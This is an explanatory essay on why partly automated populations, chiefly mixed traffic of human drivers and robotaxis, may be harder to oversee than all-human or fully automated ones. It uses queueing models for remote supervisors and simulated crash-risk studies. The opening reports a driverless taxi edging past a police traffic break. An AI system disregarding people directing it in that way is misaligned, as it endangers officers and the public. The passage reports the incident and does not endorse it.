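# Why partially automated populations may be harder to oversee than fully automated ones

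## What a partly automated population is and what overseeing it takes

A partly automated population, or mixed population, is a group of people and automated systems that act in the same environment and affect one another. Most automation passes through this stage because machines seldom replace everyone at once. A recurring claim is that this stage is harder to oversee than either the all-human stage before it or the fully automated stage that may follow.

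Freeway traffic near San Francisco is a mixed population of human drivers and driverless cars. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers clearing debris from Interstate 280 held traffic behind their patrol cars, a routine manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo taxi came up to the stopped line and edged toward an opening near the patrol cars, while the human drivers waited. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the taxi went back into the stopped lane. The officers improvised their response and had no contact with Waymo's remote staff before or afterwards.

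Five days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", citing this episode and three Waymo cars that had driven into a construction closure. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions, and it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The cars can be a hazard even if those figures are right, because a crash rate measures only how often a machine does harm. It doesn't include the attention the cars took from several police officers who were supposed to be dealing with debris.

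### Demand, capacity and shortfall

Oversight means watching what a system does, noticing when it goes wrong and being able to step in. The automated share is the fraction of a population, or of its work, that is automated. Traffic papers call it the penetration rate.

Oversight demand is the amount of human attention needed to keep failures below a chosen level, so it can't be measured until someone chooses that level. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, define this precisely for remote supervisors, who watch automated cars from a distance and can take control of them. They set a tolerable fraction of cases in which a car needs a supervisor and none is free, then look for the smallest number of supervisors that keeps the actual fraction within that limit. With the same cars on the same road, a company that accepts one unattended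 case in a thousand can hire fewer supervisors than a company that accepts one in a million.

Oversight capacity is the amount of competent human attention available when it is needed. When demand exceeds capacity, the difference is the oversight shortfall. Waymo, for example, has remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, but the officers on Interstate 280 had no way to contact them, so the only capacity available was the people in the patrol cars.

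These terms are adapted from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as demand minus the oversight that people actually carry out, whereas the shortfall here is demand minus oversight capacity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that an organisation can leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence, so the gap is at least as large as the shortfall.

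### Populations and machines

A car that steers itself on the freeway and returns control to the driver in town is a partly automated machine, and the driver oversees it. If half the cars on a road drive themselves entirely and humans drive the other half, the cars form a partly automated population, even though no single car is partly automated. If every car instead had the same driver-assistance system, each machine would be partly automated but the population would be uniform.

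The distinction affects who does the overseeing. Someone who buys an assisted car has agreed to watch it, but someone driving in the lane beside a robotaxi has made no such agreement and sees only the outside of the vehicle. Findings about a person and their own machine therefore do not apply to a population without further argument. There are many more of these findings than findings about populations. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the literature concerns one human with one system, while many systems in use involve large numbers of both.

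In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study consumers who may or may not let a software agent schedule their appliances. They note a related gap in the work on designing such agents, much of which assumes that everybody adopts them, although real adoption is voluntary and gradual. They also found that partial adoption could still improve the outcome for the whole population, which suggests that a mixed population is not bad in itself. Under some conditions, however, the consumers without agents gained disproportionately.

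### Three versions of the claim

"Oversight is hardest in the middle" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be evidence against another.

In the head-count version, the total number of supervisors needed has a mid-transition peak, meaning that it is highest at some automated share between 0 and 100%. In the per-machine version, the number of supervisors needed per machine peaks. In the fixed-staff version, the number of supervisors stays constant and failures peak.

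If a fleet grows from 100 cars to 1,000 while its supervisors grow from 10 to 50, the number of supervisors rises fivefold but the number per car halves. The number per car matters to a firm working out the cost of a ride, and the total matters to whoever has to find and train the 40 additional supervisors. A third measure holds the staff fixed, to describe what happens if no more supervisors are found. Hickert and colleagues calculate all three for cars merging onto a highway and find that they do not rise and fall together. With a fixed staff and cars that can communicate, supervision is hardest when roughly half the vehicles are automated.

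### Counting mixed meetings

The simplest reason to expect a peak comes from counting how often people and machines meet. If individuals meet in random pairs and a share p of them are machines, the chance that the first of a pair is a machine and the second a person is p(1−p). The opposite order has the same chance, so a fraction 2p(1−p) of meetings are mixed.

| Automated share p | Two people | Person and machine | Two machines |
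|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The share of mixed meetings changes most when automation is just beginning or nearly complete. Automating the first tenth of the population raises the share from zero to 18%, while going from p = 0.4 to p = 0.5 adds two percentage points.

The count assumes that everyone meets others equally often. A robotaxi that drives all day meets far more cars than a private car that is mostly parked, so p has to be the share of traffic, not of registered vehicles. The count also assumes that vehicles meet in pairs. In a group of five, such as the cars around a busy junction, the chance that both kinds are present is 1 − p⁵ − (1−p)⁵, which is 41% at p = 0.1 and 94% at p = 0.5. In larger groups, the chance stays close to its peak over a wider range of p.

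Random mixing is the assumption most likely to fail. Reserving a lane for automated vehicles, for example, deliberately clusters them. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) simulates a single lane of cars using the share of automated cars, p, and a clustering intensity, O. O is 0 when a car's type does not depend on the type of the car ahead, and 1 when every car follows one of its own type. Under the paper's formulas, the fraction of adjacent pairs that are mixed is 2(1−O)p(1−p). At equal shares, raising O from 0 to 0.5 cuts mixed pairs from 50% to 25%, while an O of −1, where the two types strictly alternate, raises them to 100%. With O held constant, the mixed fraction still peaks at p = 0.5, and only the height of the peak depends on O.

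None of this yet concerns oversight. To get from meetings to attention, let a meeting of two people require an amount of attention a, a mixed meeting b, and a meeting of two machines c. Average demand per meeting is then

a(1−p)² + 2bp(1−p) + cp².

This expression has a maximum strictly between 0 and 1 only if b is larger than both a and c, so the argument from counting depends on mixed meetings needing the most attention. If two machines together need more attention than a machine and a person, there is no peak in the middle. When there is one, it lies at p = (b−a)/(2b−a−c). With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, the peak is at 40% automation. With c = 2 instead, it is at 67%.

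Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles*, gave an early reason to think that partly automated populations are harder to oversee than fully automated ones. Human drivers make eye contact and act on the response, and they form expectations from the kind of vehicle they see and who is driving it. With a self-driving car, there is no eye contact and the expectations may be wrong. Sivak and Schoettle concluded that safety might worsen during the transition to self-driving cars, at least for conventional vehicles, and that the transition would last decades because the average American car was then 11.4 years old. They also listed police directing traffic among the situations that would challenge self-driving cars. They did not measure any of these effects and left open how important they are.

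A driving-simulator experiment supports only half of the argument. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive among automated trucks at shares from 20% to 80%. Drivers spent 8% of their following time behind a truck at the lowest share and 48% at the highest. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change, but they kept longer gaps behind trucks, so the time they spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Who met whom explained the result, as assumed in the count. However, the mixed meetings were the more cautious ones, perhaps only because people keep their distance from trucks whoever is driving.

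The simulations by Lyu and colleagues point further the other way. In most of the conditions examined, automated followers were more prone than human ones to amplify slow disturbances, and clustering them so that they followed one another made the amplification worse. Neither study measured oversight, so b, a and c remain unknown for roads, and there is no reason to expect their values to be the same in a warehouse.

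Even if mixed meetings are the difficult ones, counting them supports only two of the three versions of the claim. The count implies a peak in the head count, and failures with a fixed staff should follow the head count as long as the staff stay equally competent. But the number of mixed meetings per machine is proportional to 2p(1−p)/p, or 2(1−p), which falls steadily from the first machine onwards. A robotaxi meets the most human drivers when it is the only robotaxi on the road. A per-machine peak would need another cause, such as companies starting with easy streets and moving on to hard ones.

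### What full automation could make easier

The claim also requires oversight to become easier once the whole population is automated. A common set of rules could help. For example, engineers could write a single procedure for merging, so that no car would have to predict another's next move from how it creeps forward. Hickert and colleagues suggest that coordination among cars might solve merging if every car were automated, and that human drivers make this much more difficult, if not impossible.

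Records would also be fuller. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs of their intermediate work, and an overseer can monitor the systems continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with people. The same paper gives reasons the records might not be enough, including that machines produce more work to review and that people may find that work harder to understand.

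On a fully automated freeway, the Highway Patrol could in principle stop the traffic with one central message. Schemes like this tend to need everyone to take part, as Perera and colleagues say of centrally controlled electricity use. If that holds on roads, oversight would become easier only late in the process of automation, and then suddenly. With 95% of cars automated, officers would still need patrol cars to hold back the remaining 5%, as well as a channel to the machines. The authority would run two systems of oversight at once for a while, which is a reason to expect a peak in difficulty apart from the number of meetings. However, a single fault can affect all the machines at once if they are uniform, and on some arguments this makes full automation harder to oversee.

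### Bainbridge's ironies

The points above all concern demand. The classic account of how automation affects capacity is the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about control rooms in the process industries. She wrote that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

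Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may make the process oscillate when he takes over, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant or his own actions are at fault. He also lacks a sense of the process's current state, which manual operators used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Since a takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, he needs more skill than average but is likely to have less.

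Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Computers are often used because they work faster and weigh more variables than a person can, so a person cannot check their decisions in real time. Bainbridge added that the first generation of human monitors relied on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, which their successors would not have. Operators stay in practice where alarms are frequent, so the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

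She wrote about a single partly automated process, so applying her argument to a population takes some care. In a mixed population, people who still do the work by hand are a reserve of practised supervisors. That reserve shrinks as the automated share rises, so the capacity for oversight may fall while the need for it is still growing. But the difficulty she describes keeps deepening as interventions become rarer, and ends only if no task is left for a person. She doubted that this would happen, and expected people to keep a substantial part in automated systems. On its own, her argument implies that the worst point is close to full automation, well past the middle.

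## Automated cars merging into human traffic: how many supervisors are needed

Hickert and colleagues calculated how much human attention automated cars need when merging onto a highway, as the automated share of traffic varies. Bainbridge's argument gives no way to make such a calculation. Hickert's team first posted the work in December 2021, and chose merging because it is difficult for automated cars and a mistake at highway speed can kill. In their imagined system, cars cruise by themselves and a remote supervisor takes control for the merge. Nobody runs such a service yet. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* describes both remote supervision and coordination between cars as hypothetical at high speeds.

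If a supervisor handles every merge, one supervisor could look after 18 cars on the highway, because a 15-mile trip at 50 mph takes 18 minutes and a merge takes perhaps 60 seconds of the supervisor's time. About a third of American driving is on highways, so one supervisor could look after roughly 50 cars in all. This is the paper's rough estimate, and it assumes that merges arrive one after another with no gaps or overlaps. The paper's full method drops that assumption and leaves out merges in which no collision is possible.

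### When a merging car calls a supervisor

A merging automated car calls a supervisor if both it and at least one vehicle already on the highway could reach the merge point within the next few seconds. If only one of them could get there in that time, they can't collide there, and the car merges by itself.

The furthest a vehicle could travel is vt + ½at², where v is its present speed, t is the time horizon and a is its maximum acceleration. A car doing 25 metres per second (56 mph) that can accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared could cover 125 + 19 = 144 metres in five seconds. It therefore counts as a possible conflict if it is 140 metres short of the merge point, but not yet if it is 150 metres short. The horizon has to be long enough for a person to take over safely. Hickert and colleagues use five to eight seconds, which is how long people needed in an earlier experiment.

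The rule is cautious, because drivers seldom accelerate as hard as they can and most merges that trigger a call would have gone well anyway. An unanswered call therefore carries some risk but usually doesn't end in a crash. Supervisors are human drivers who can make mistakes, so answering a call doesn't guarantee safety.

### The chance that nobody is free

Calls from all the ramps go to a single pool of k supervisors. A call can't wait in a queue, because the merge is seconds away, so if every supervisor is busy the car merges unsupervised. The Erlang loss formula gives the fraction of calls that go unanswered. A. K. Erlang published it in 1917, and telephone engineers use it to decide how many lines an exchange needs.

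The formula uses two rates. The first, λ, is the average number of calls per minute. It equals the number of automated cars arriving per minute across all ramps times the probability that some highway vehicle could reach the merge point. The paper writes this probability as P(C_in), where C stands for a potential conflict and "in" for the vehicles already in the traffic. The second rate, μ, is the number of merges one supervisor can complete per minute, so 1/μ is the average time per merge. The ratio A = λ/μ, called the offered load, is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them, so it is a natural measure of oversight demand.

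The fraction of calls that find nobody free is then

Pₖ = (Aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!),

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. To see where this comes from, suppose that n supervisors are busy. New calls raise the number at rate λ, and completed merges lower it at rate nμ, since each of the n is working through a merge. Over a long period, moves from n−1 up to n must be as frequent as moves back down. The probability that n are busy is therefore A/n times the probability that n−1 are. Repeating the step from zero upwards gives terms of the form Aⁿ/n!, and dividing the last of them by their sum gives the fraction of time during which all k are busy. If calls arrive at random, without regard to how busy the supervisors are, the same fraction of calls goes unanswered.

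With four calls a minute lasting 30 seconds each, λ is 4, μ is 2 and A is 2. Two supervisors would miss 40% of the calls, even though an average of two are needed at a time. Five supervisors would miss about 4%. A company sizes its team by raising k until Pₖ falls within its chosen limit.

Hickert and colleagues also require λ to be smaller than μ, which is a harmless mistake. A condition of that kind applies to a system in which calls wait, because the queue grows without limit if calls arrive faster than the whole team can handle them. In a loss system, where unanswered calls disappear, no queue forms. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the example of an offered load of 10,000 with 9,970 servers. A waiting system would be unstable under that load, but a loss system would turn away only 0.99% of calls.

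The paper's own settings also violate the condition that λ be smaller than μ. With 10,000 cars merging per hour and 30 seconds per merge, one supervisor completes 120 merges an hour (μ). If half the cars are automated and 40% of merges involve a possible conflict, a probability used in the paper's appendix, supervisors receive 2,000 calls an hour (λ), nearly 17 times μ. If λ were smaller than μ, fewer than one supervisor would be busy on average, and there would be little need to work out how to staff a large team.

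The derivation assumes that merge times follow an exponential distribution, in which some merges take almost no time. The authors acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but their concern is unnecessary. According to *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, the loss formula depends only on the average service time, not on the shape of the distribution. The assumption about how calls arrive matters much more.

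### Unconnected, connected and cooperative cars

P(C_in) depends on what information a merging car has about the traffic it is joining. Hickert and colleagues model the highway as a single-lane ring road with R vehicles, S of them automated. The fraction of the ring that a vehicle could cover within the horizon is d, which is probably between 0.08 and 0.11, based on interstates in California and Washington.

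An unconnected automated car can't communicate with other vehicles, so a car on the ramp has to treat it like a human driver and assume that it may accelerate as hard as possible. Each of the R vehicles has a probability d of being within reach of the merge point, so P(C_in) is at most Rd. Rd is an upper bound because adding the probabilities counts cases twice when two vehicles are within reach.

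A connected car broadcasts where it will be over the next few seconds. The ramp car then faces a conflict only if the connected car will be at the merge point, so the stretch of road that matters shrinks from about 144 metres to the length of a car. If l is the car's length as a fraction of the ring, the bound becomes (R−S)d + Sl. A human driver who brakes suddenly could force the connected car to change its plan. The paper argues that this is seldom a danger, because a driver close enough to cause trouble would usually have triggered a call already.

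A cooperative car is connected and also makes room. If it slows down to let someone merge, it holds back every vehicle behind it. Only human drivers between the nearest cooperative car and the merge point can then trigger a call. When all vehicles are scattered evenly and independently round the ring, a human driver at distance h from the merge point is ahead of all S cooperative cars with probability (1−h)ˢ. Adding this up over distances from 0 to d gives the probability that a particular human driver triggers a call:

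(1 − (1−d)ˢ⁺¹) ÷ (S+1).

In the paper's example, where d is 0.1, five cooperative cars reduce the probability from 0.1 to 0.078, or by 22%. Traffic also tends to bunch up behind a car that slows down, which lowers the probability further because that car blocks the drivers behind it. With bunching, the paper's preferred version gives a probability of 0.052 for five cooperative cars and 0.032 for fifteen.

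### A worked demand curve

The paper's bounds make it possible to see how demand changes with the automated share p. The following numbers are an illustration and do not appear in the paper. Take 16 vehicles on the ring, d = 0.1, 10,000 cars merging per hour and 30 seconds per merge. If every merging car were automated and called a supervisor, 10,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 83.3 supervisors would be busy on average. With connected cars, and ignoring their length, the average is

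83.3 × p × min(1, 1.6(1−p)).

The formula includes the factor p because only automated cars need supervisors. The factor 1.6(1−p) bounds P(C_in), with 16(1−p) human drivers each contributing 0.1, and the minimum caps this bound at 1. For unconnected cars, the bound exceeds 1 at every share, so demand is 83.3 × p. For cooperative cars, the formula for scattered vehicles replaces the 0.1.

| Automated share | Unconnected | Connected | Connected and cooperative |
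|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 50% | 42 | 33 | 23 |
| 70% | 58 | 28 | 17 |
| 90% | 75 | 12 | 6 |

If the automated cars are connected, demand for supervisors peaks at 33 when half the traffic is automated, but if they are unconnected, it rises steadily to 83 at full automation. The term p(1−p) is half the share of mixed meetings counted earlier, because an automated car merging among human drivers needs a supervisor and a human driver merging among automated cars doesn't. Meetings between two automated cars need little supervision when the cars are connected. Without connection, they need as much as mixed meetings do, so the argument from counting mixed meetings fails.

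Cooperation lowers the peak to about 23 busy supervisors and moves it to a lower automated share, near 40%. With the paper's probabilities for bunched traffic, the peak is about 15 supervisors and occurs when 6 of the 16 cars are automated. Each additional cooperative car replaces one human driver and also makes the remaining human drivers less likely to trigger a call, so demand starts falling at a lower automated share.

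These shapes match those Hickert and colleagues calculated for a large road network. With a fixed number of supervisors, coverage falls steadily as automation grows if the cars are unconnected. If the cars are connected, coverage dips and then recovers, so they conclude that traffic is hardest to supervise when the shares of automated and human-driven cars are roughly equal. With cooperative cars, the dip occurs at a smaller automated share, an effect they leave for future study.

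The dip in reliability can be deep even when the demand curve is fairly flat. In the worked example with connected cars, a team of 45 misses about one call in 10,000 at a 30% share. At 50%, demand is only a third higher, but the team misses about one call in 100. At 70%, the miss rate falls back to one in 1,300. A company that hired its team at 30% and saw almost no missed calls would have little warning that the miss rate would rise about a hundredfold by 50%.

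In the paper's cooperative case, demand per car falls as the automated share rises, with no peak, so each supervisor can look after more cars. Part of the fall comes from scale, not from how the cars drive, because random surges matter less in a bigger pool. In the worked example with unconnected cars, missing no more than 1% of calls takes 16 supervisors for 1,000 merging automated cars an hour but only 100 for 10,000.

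Hickert and colleagues therefore emphasise that supervision becomes more manageable as automated cars spread, and that preventing calls works better than adding staff. When 30% of cars are automated, the team that covers 99.9999% of calls if the cars cooperate covers just over 90% if they don't. MIT News puts the ratio with cooperation at one supervisor for every 47 automated cars. The paper's finding that supervision is hardest at intermediate shares is secondary. It holds for the total number of supervisors needed and for how well a fixed staff copes, but not for the number of supervisors per car.

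The location of the peak also depends on how busy the road is. The bound counts overlaps twice. If the vehicles' positions are independent, the exact probability that a human driver is within reach is 1 − 0.9^(16(1−p)). Using this probability in the worked example moves the peak for connected cars from 50% to about 60%. With 32 vehicles on the ring instead of 16, the peak moves to about two-thirds. A single human driver within reach is enough to trigger a call, so replacing drivers on a crowded road has little effect until few are left.

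### A simulation from real traffic counts

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) applies the first paper's rule for calling a supervisor to simulated traffic on the interstates of three Californian counties. It uses counts from road sensors to reconstruct the 24 hours of Wednesday 1 August 2018, second by second, at 1,097 merge points, whereas the first paper's ring road does not represent a particular place or day. The simulated roads have several lanes, and a cooperative car makes room by changing lanes when there is space.

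They ran the simulation at automated shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The table gives the average number of busy supervisors over the day.

| County | Type of car | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Unconnected | 7.2 | 14.4 | 21.5 |
| Orange | Connected | 6.3 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Orange | Cooperative | 5.8 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| San Bernardino | Unconnected | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| San Bernardino | Connected | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
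| San Bernardino | Cooperative | 4.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Los Angeles | Unconnected | 8.1 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| Los Angeles | Connected | 7.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Los Angeles | Cooperative | 7.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

As predicted, demand from unconnected cars is almost exactly proportional to their share, and demand from the other two types grows more and more slowly. Demand per car also falls. In Los Angeles County, the number of cooperative cars triples between the first column and the last, but the average number of busy supervisors rises only from 7 to 12.

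Average demand for supervisors is higher at 75% automated cars than at 50% in every row, so it does not peak at equal shares. The difference is only slight for connected and cooperative cars in San Bernardino County. The highest number of supervisors needed at any moment follows the same pattern, except with cooperative cars in San Bernardino County, where it rises from 20 to 33 and then falls to 30. The simulations did not include any share above 75%, so the results can't show whether demand eventually falls.

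A rough extrapolation suggests that total demand would peak before all cars are automated. For connected cars, demand divided by the automated share falls in nearly a straight line as that share rises in all three counties. If the line continued, total demand would peak at a share of about 65% in San Bernardino County, 78% in Los Angeles County and 85% in Orange County. San Bernardino also has the fewest possible conflicts per merge, so its early peak fits the crowding explanation. The other two counties peak in the wrong order for that explanation, so something else must matter too, perhaps the layout of the ramps.

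Demand in the simulation also varies widely over a day. With unconnected cars at a 25% share in Los Angeles County, 8 supervisors are busy on average but 32 are needed at the busiest moment. If calls came at a constant average rate, the chance of needing 32 at any given moment would be below one in a billion under the loss formula's assumptions. A team has to be large enough for rush hours, so it will be underused for the rest of the day. Sharing one team among the three counties reduces the total needed, and the reduction grows as the required reliability rises.

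Hickert and colleagues (2024) found that, with the same number of supervisors, cooperative cars cut the fraction of unanswered calls by a factor of ten at a 25% share and by a factor of a million at 75%. These ratios deserve less confidence than the supervisor counts, which come straight from the simulation. The researchers calculated the ratios with the loss formula, but they define the service rate as the average time per merge, which is the reciprocal of the rate. If this is more than a misprint, it affects the ratios.

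### How much connection a peak requires

Both studies assume that if automated cars are connected, they are all connected to one another. Relaxing this assumption in the worked example moves the peak in demand. Let q be the fraction of automated cars whose plans a merging car can receive. The rest count as unpredictable, like human drivers, so demand is proportional to p(1−qp), which peaks at p = 1/(2q). The peak is at 50% if q is 1 and at 67% if q is 0.75. If q is 0.5 or less, demand rises all the way to full automation.

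Competition between companies alone could remove the peak. If two firms run equally large fleets and each shares plans only among its own cars, a merging car can predict half of the automated traffic, so q is 0.5. Full automation is then harder to supervise than mixed traffic. A common standard for exchanging plans would restore the peak and the decline after it.

Direct communication between vehicles is still rare. China has the most ambitious government programme for it, based on a cellular technology called C-V2X, and TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports that about 4% of vehicles there had it in 2025. The forecast for 2030 is about 25%. These figures don't directly give a value of q, because they cover all vehicles and a robotaxi company could equip its whole fleet from the start. But they suggest that a merging car won't soon be able to rely on receiving messages from every vehicle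 it meets.

Calls unrelated to merging similarly weaken the peak. An automated car may need help with debris or a blocked lane however many of the surrounding cars are automated, so demand for this help grows in proportion to p. In the worked example, an automated car in all-human traffic can generate up to 48 seconds of conflict time per merge under the bound. If each automated car also needs 24 seconds of other help per merge, the peak moves from 50% to 75% automation. If it needs 48 seconds or more, total demand keeps rising until full automation.

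### Independence, traffic flow and human behaviour

The loss formula assumes that calls are independent, but traffic lights release cars onto ramps in groups, and a fault in shared software can cause many cars to ask for help at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. In the system they considered, a car simulates several possible futures before it reaches a difficult spot and sends each one to a different person, so even one car creates a batch. They found that batches strongly affect a centre's performance, but still concluded that remote support needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car.

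At the peak in the worked example, 33 supervisors are busy on average. If calls arrive one at a time and there are always enough supervisors, the number who are busy has a standard deviation of about 6. If the same calls arrive in groups of five, and merge times are exponentially distributed, the standard deviation is 10. The average is still 33, but a company needs about ten more supervisors to keep the same small chance of running out.

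Another assumption is that one supervisor handles one merge at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment in which remote operators guided automated vehicles past road works, found that operators could handle several simultaneous requests, within limits. Participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. The number they could handle depended largely on how long a vehicle could be left alone, which may be a while at road works. A car about to merge at highway speed can't be left alone, so the assumption is probably right for merging but too strict for slower tasks.

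The calculation in the first paper also requires free-flowing traffic. In congestion, a merging car may have to wait at the end of the ramp, within reach of the merge point the whole time, so its call lasts longer. Cooperation could cause congestion, since the model allows a cooperative car to stop on the highway to let another in. The lane changes in the 2024 simulation are a more realistic form of help, and reduced average speed by at most about 3%.

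Both studies assume that human drivers follow the same rules whatever share of cars is automated. Real drivers may learn that automated cars give way and start cutting in front of them, or they may keep a longer distance, as the drivers in Chen and colleagues' truck experiment did. Either habit would change how often a merge needs supervision, and the effect would grow as people met more automated cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, notes that few models include this adaptation. No large dataset tracks people's behaviour over time at different automated shares, so nobody can yet check the demand curve against a real road.

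The supervisors in these models are always alert. The five-second horizon in the 2024 study rests partly on an analysis of 129 experiments, in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were under five seconds. Because these are averages, some people took longer even in the faster experiments, and a remote supervisor also has to understand the scene from a screen. According to the study, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, answered 98% of remote requests within three seconds, but answering a request is only the first step in taking control.

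Keeping supervisors alert is probably harder after the peak than before it. At a 25% share of cooperative cars in Los Angeles County, the busiest moment requires 25 supervisors and the average is 7. If each merge took 30 seconds, a member of a 25-person team would get a call about every two minutes. Hickert and colleagues suggest in the 2024 study that this slack could make the job easier, and at that pace it may well. With the same team at a much higher share, calls from cooperative cars would be rare, and supervisors would spend their shifts in the kind of waiting Bainbridge described. The loss formula would still show almost perfect coverage, because it treats an inattentive supervisor as available.

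## Crash risk in simulated traffic as the share of automated cars rises

Sivak and Schoettle were concerned that traffic could become more dangerous while people and machines share the road. Staffing calculations like those for merging cars do not test this, because they count requests for help. Automated cars are still too small a part of traffic for crash records to show whether it happens, so researchers simulate mixed traffic and count near-crashes, known as traffic conflicts. In some simulations conflicts peak at a low or middle share of automated cars, and in others they fall from the first automated car onwards.

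### How a simulation counts near-crashes

A traffic simulator moves every vehicle forward in small time steps, often a tenth of a second long, using rules for how drivers follow the car ahead and change lanes. A second program searches the recorded paths for vehicles on course to collide. The usual test is the time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car doing 30 metres per second is 12 metres behind one doing 20, they will collide in 1.2 seconds unless one of them changes speed. The US Federal Highway Administration's program, which many researchers use, counts a conflict when this time is 1.5 seconds or less. For crossing paths, researchers often use the post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

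Engineers validated these cutoffs on human drivers. *Studying traffic safety during the transition period* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023) halves the cutoff to 0.75 seconds when the vehicle behind is highly automated, because machines react faster than people. Under this rule, the 1.2-second approach above counts as a conflict only if a person is driving the rear car. Other teams have used cutoffs between 0.5 and 1 second for the same reason. Shorter cutoffs are a sensible way to estimate crashes among automated cars that work properly. They are less suitable for questions about oversight, because a fast reaction helps only if the machine has detected the hazard, and people oversee machines partly in case they fail to detect one.

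Conflict counts are only indirect evidence about oversight, since nobody in these simulations supervises the automated cars from outside. They come closest to the fixed-staff version of the claim, with a staff of zero. They leave out events that take up attention without a near-crash, such as a car stopping to wait for instructions. They also record danger too late for a remote supervisor to act on it. A supervisor who needs about five seconds to take over can't prevent a collision 1.5 seconds away, and would have to step in earlier, in many situations that would have ended well anyway.

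### Simulations with a peak

In *Assessing Traffic-Flow Safety at Various Levels of Autonomous-Vehicle Market Penetration*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2024) simulated a 640-metre section of the US-101 freeway. Conflicts rose with the automated share up to 30% and fell from 40% onwards. The team assumed that automated cars can avoid dangerous situations and attributed the fall to these cars replacing conventional ones, so the fall largely follows from that assumption. The rise is more informative, because cars that avoid danger should reduce conflicts from the start unless they make driving harder for the people around them. Shin and colleagues recommend reserving two lanes for automated cars until their share reaches 30%, and using mixed lanes after that.

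Based on the earlier count of mixed meetings, and assuming two automated cars never come into conflict, a meeting between a human-driven car and an automated one would have to be 1.75 times as likely to cause a conflict as a meeting between two human-driven cars to produce the peak at 30%. Total conflicts at the peak would then be about 22% higher than in all-human traffic.

Guériau and Dusparic found a rise of similar size in a study that Miqdady and colleagues review. The study covered a motorway, a national road and city streets, with automated shares of up to 70%. Compared with human drivers alone, low automated shares produced 30% more conflicts and high shares 50% to 80% fewer. Guériau and Dusparic also used the 0.75-second cutoff for automated followers, so the rise at low shares did not come from holding automated cars to a stricter standard. However, they found that congestion contributed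 more to conflicts than the automated share did.

The evidence from roundabouts is weaker. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, tested a planning method for automated cars on a two-lane roundabout without traffic lights. They counted a violation when the post-encroachment time was under one second. The violation rate was 3.7% at an automated share of 42.8%, about 3.2% up to a share of 57.1%, and 0.9% at shares of two-thirds or more. But rates at shares between 20% and 33.3% ranged from 1.0% to 3.7%, and they did not test all-human traffic. Their main mixed scenario had only eight vehicles, so replacing one human driver with an automated car changes the share by 12.5 percentage points.

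The evidence that crash risk falls as traffic nears full automation is stronger than the evidence that it rises first. With half the cars automated, the paper's best method led to collisions in 2% of cases, compared with none when all were automated. Two competing methods had collision rates of 29% and 33% in mixed traffic and 11% and 16% in fully automated traffic. The difficulty of predicting human drivers seems to explain much of the difference. When Lin's team gave the automated cars a model that matched the simulated human drivers exactly, collisions in mixed traffic fell to zero, though real drivers are not that predictable.

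### A steady fall in Granada

Miqdady's team found no peak in crash risk on a simulated 20-kilometre stretch of the GR-30 motorway in Granada, Spain. They compared nine fleets, simulating an hour of free-flowing traffic 15 times for each. The fleets combined human-driven cars with cars at four levels of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the car assists the driver, who remains in charge. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, and a Level 4 car needs no driver under the conditions it was designed for.

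| Human-driven | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Average conflicts |
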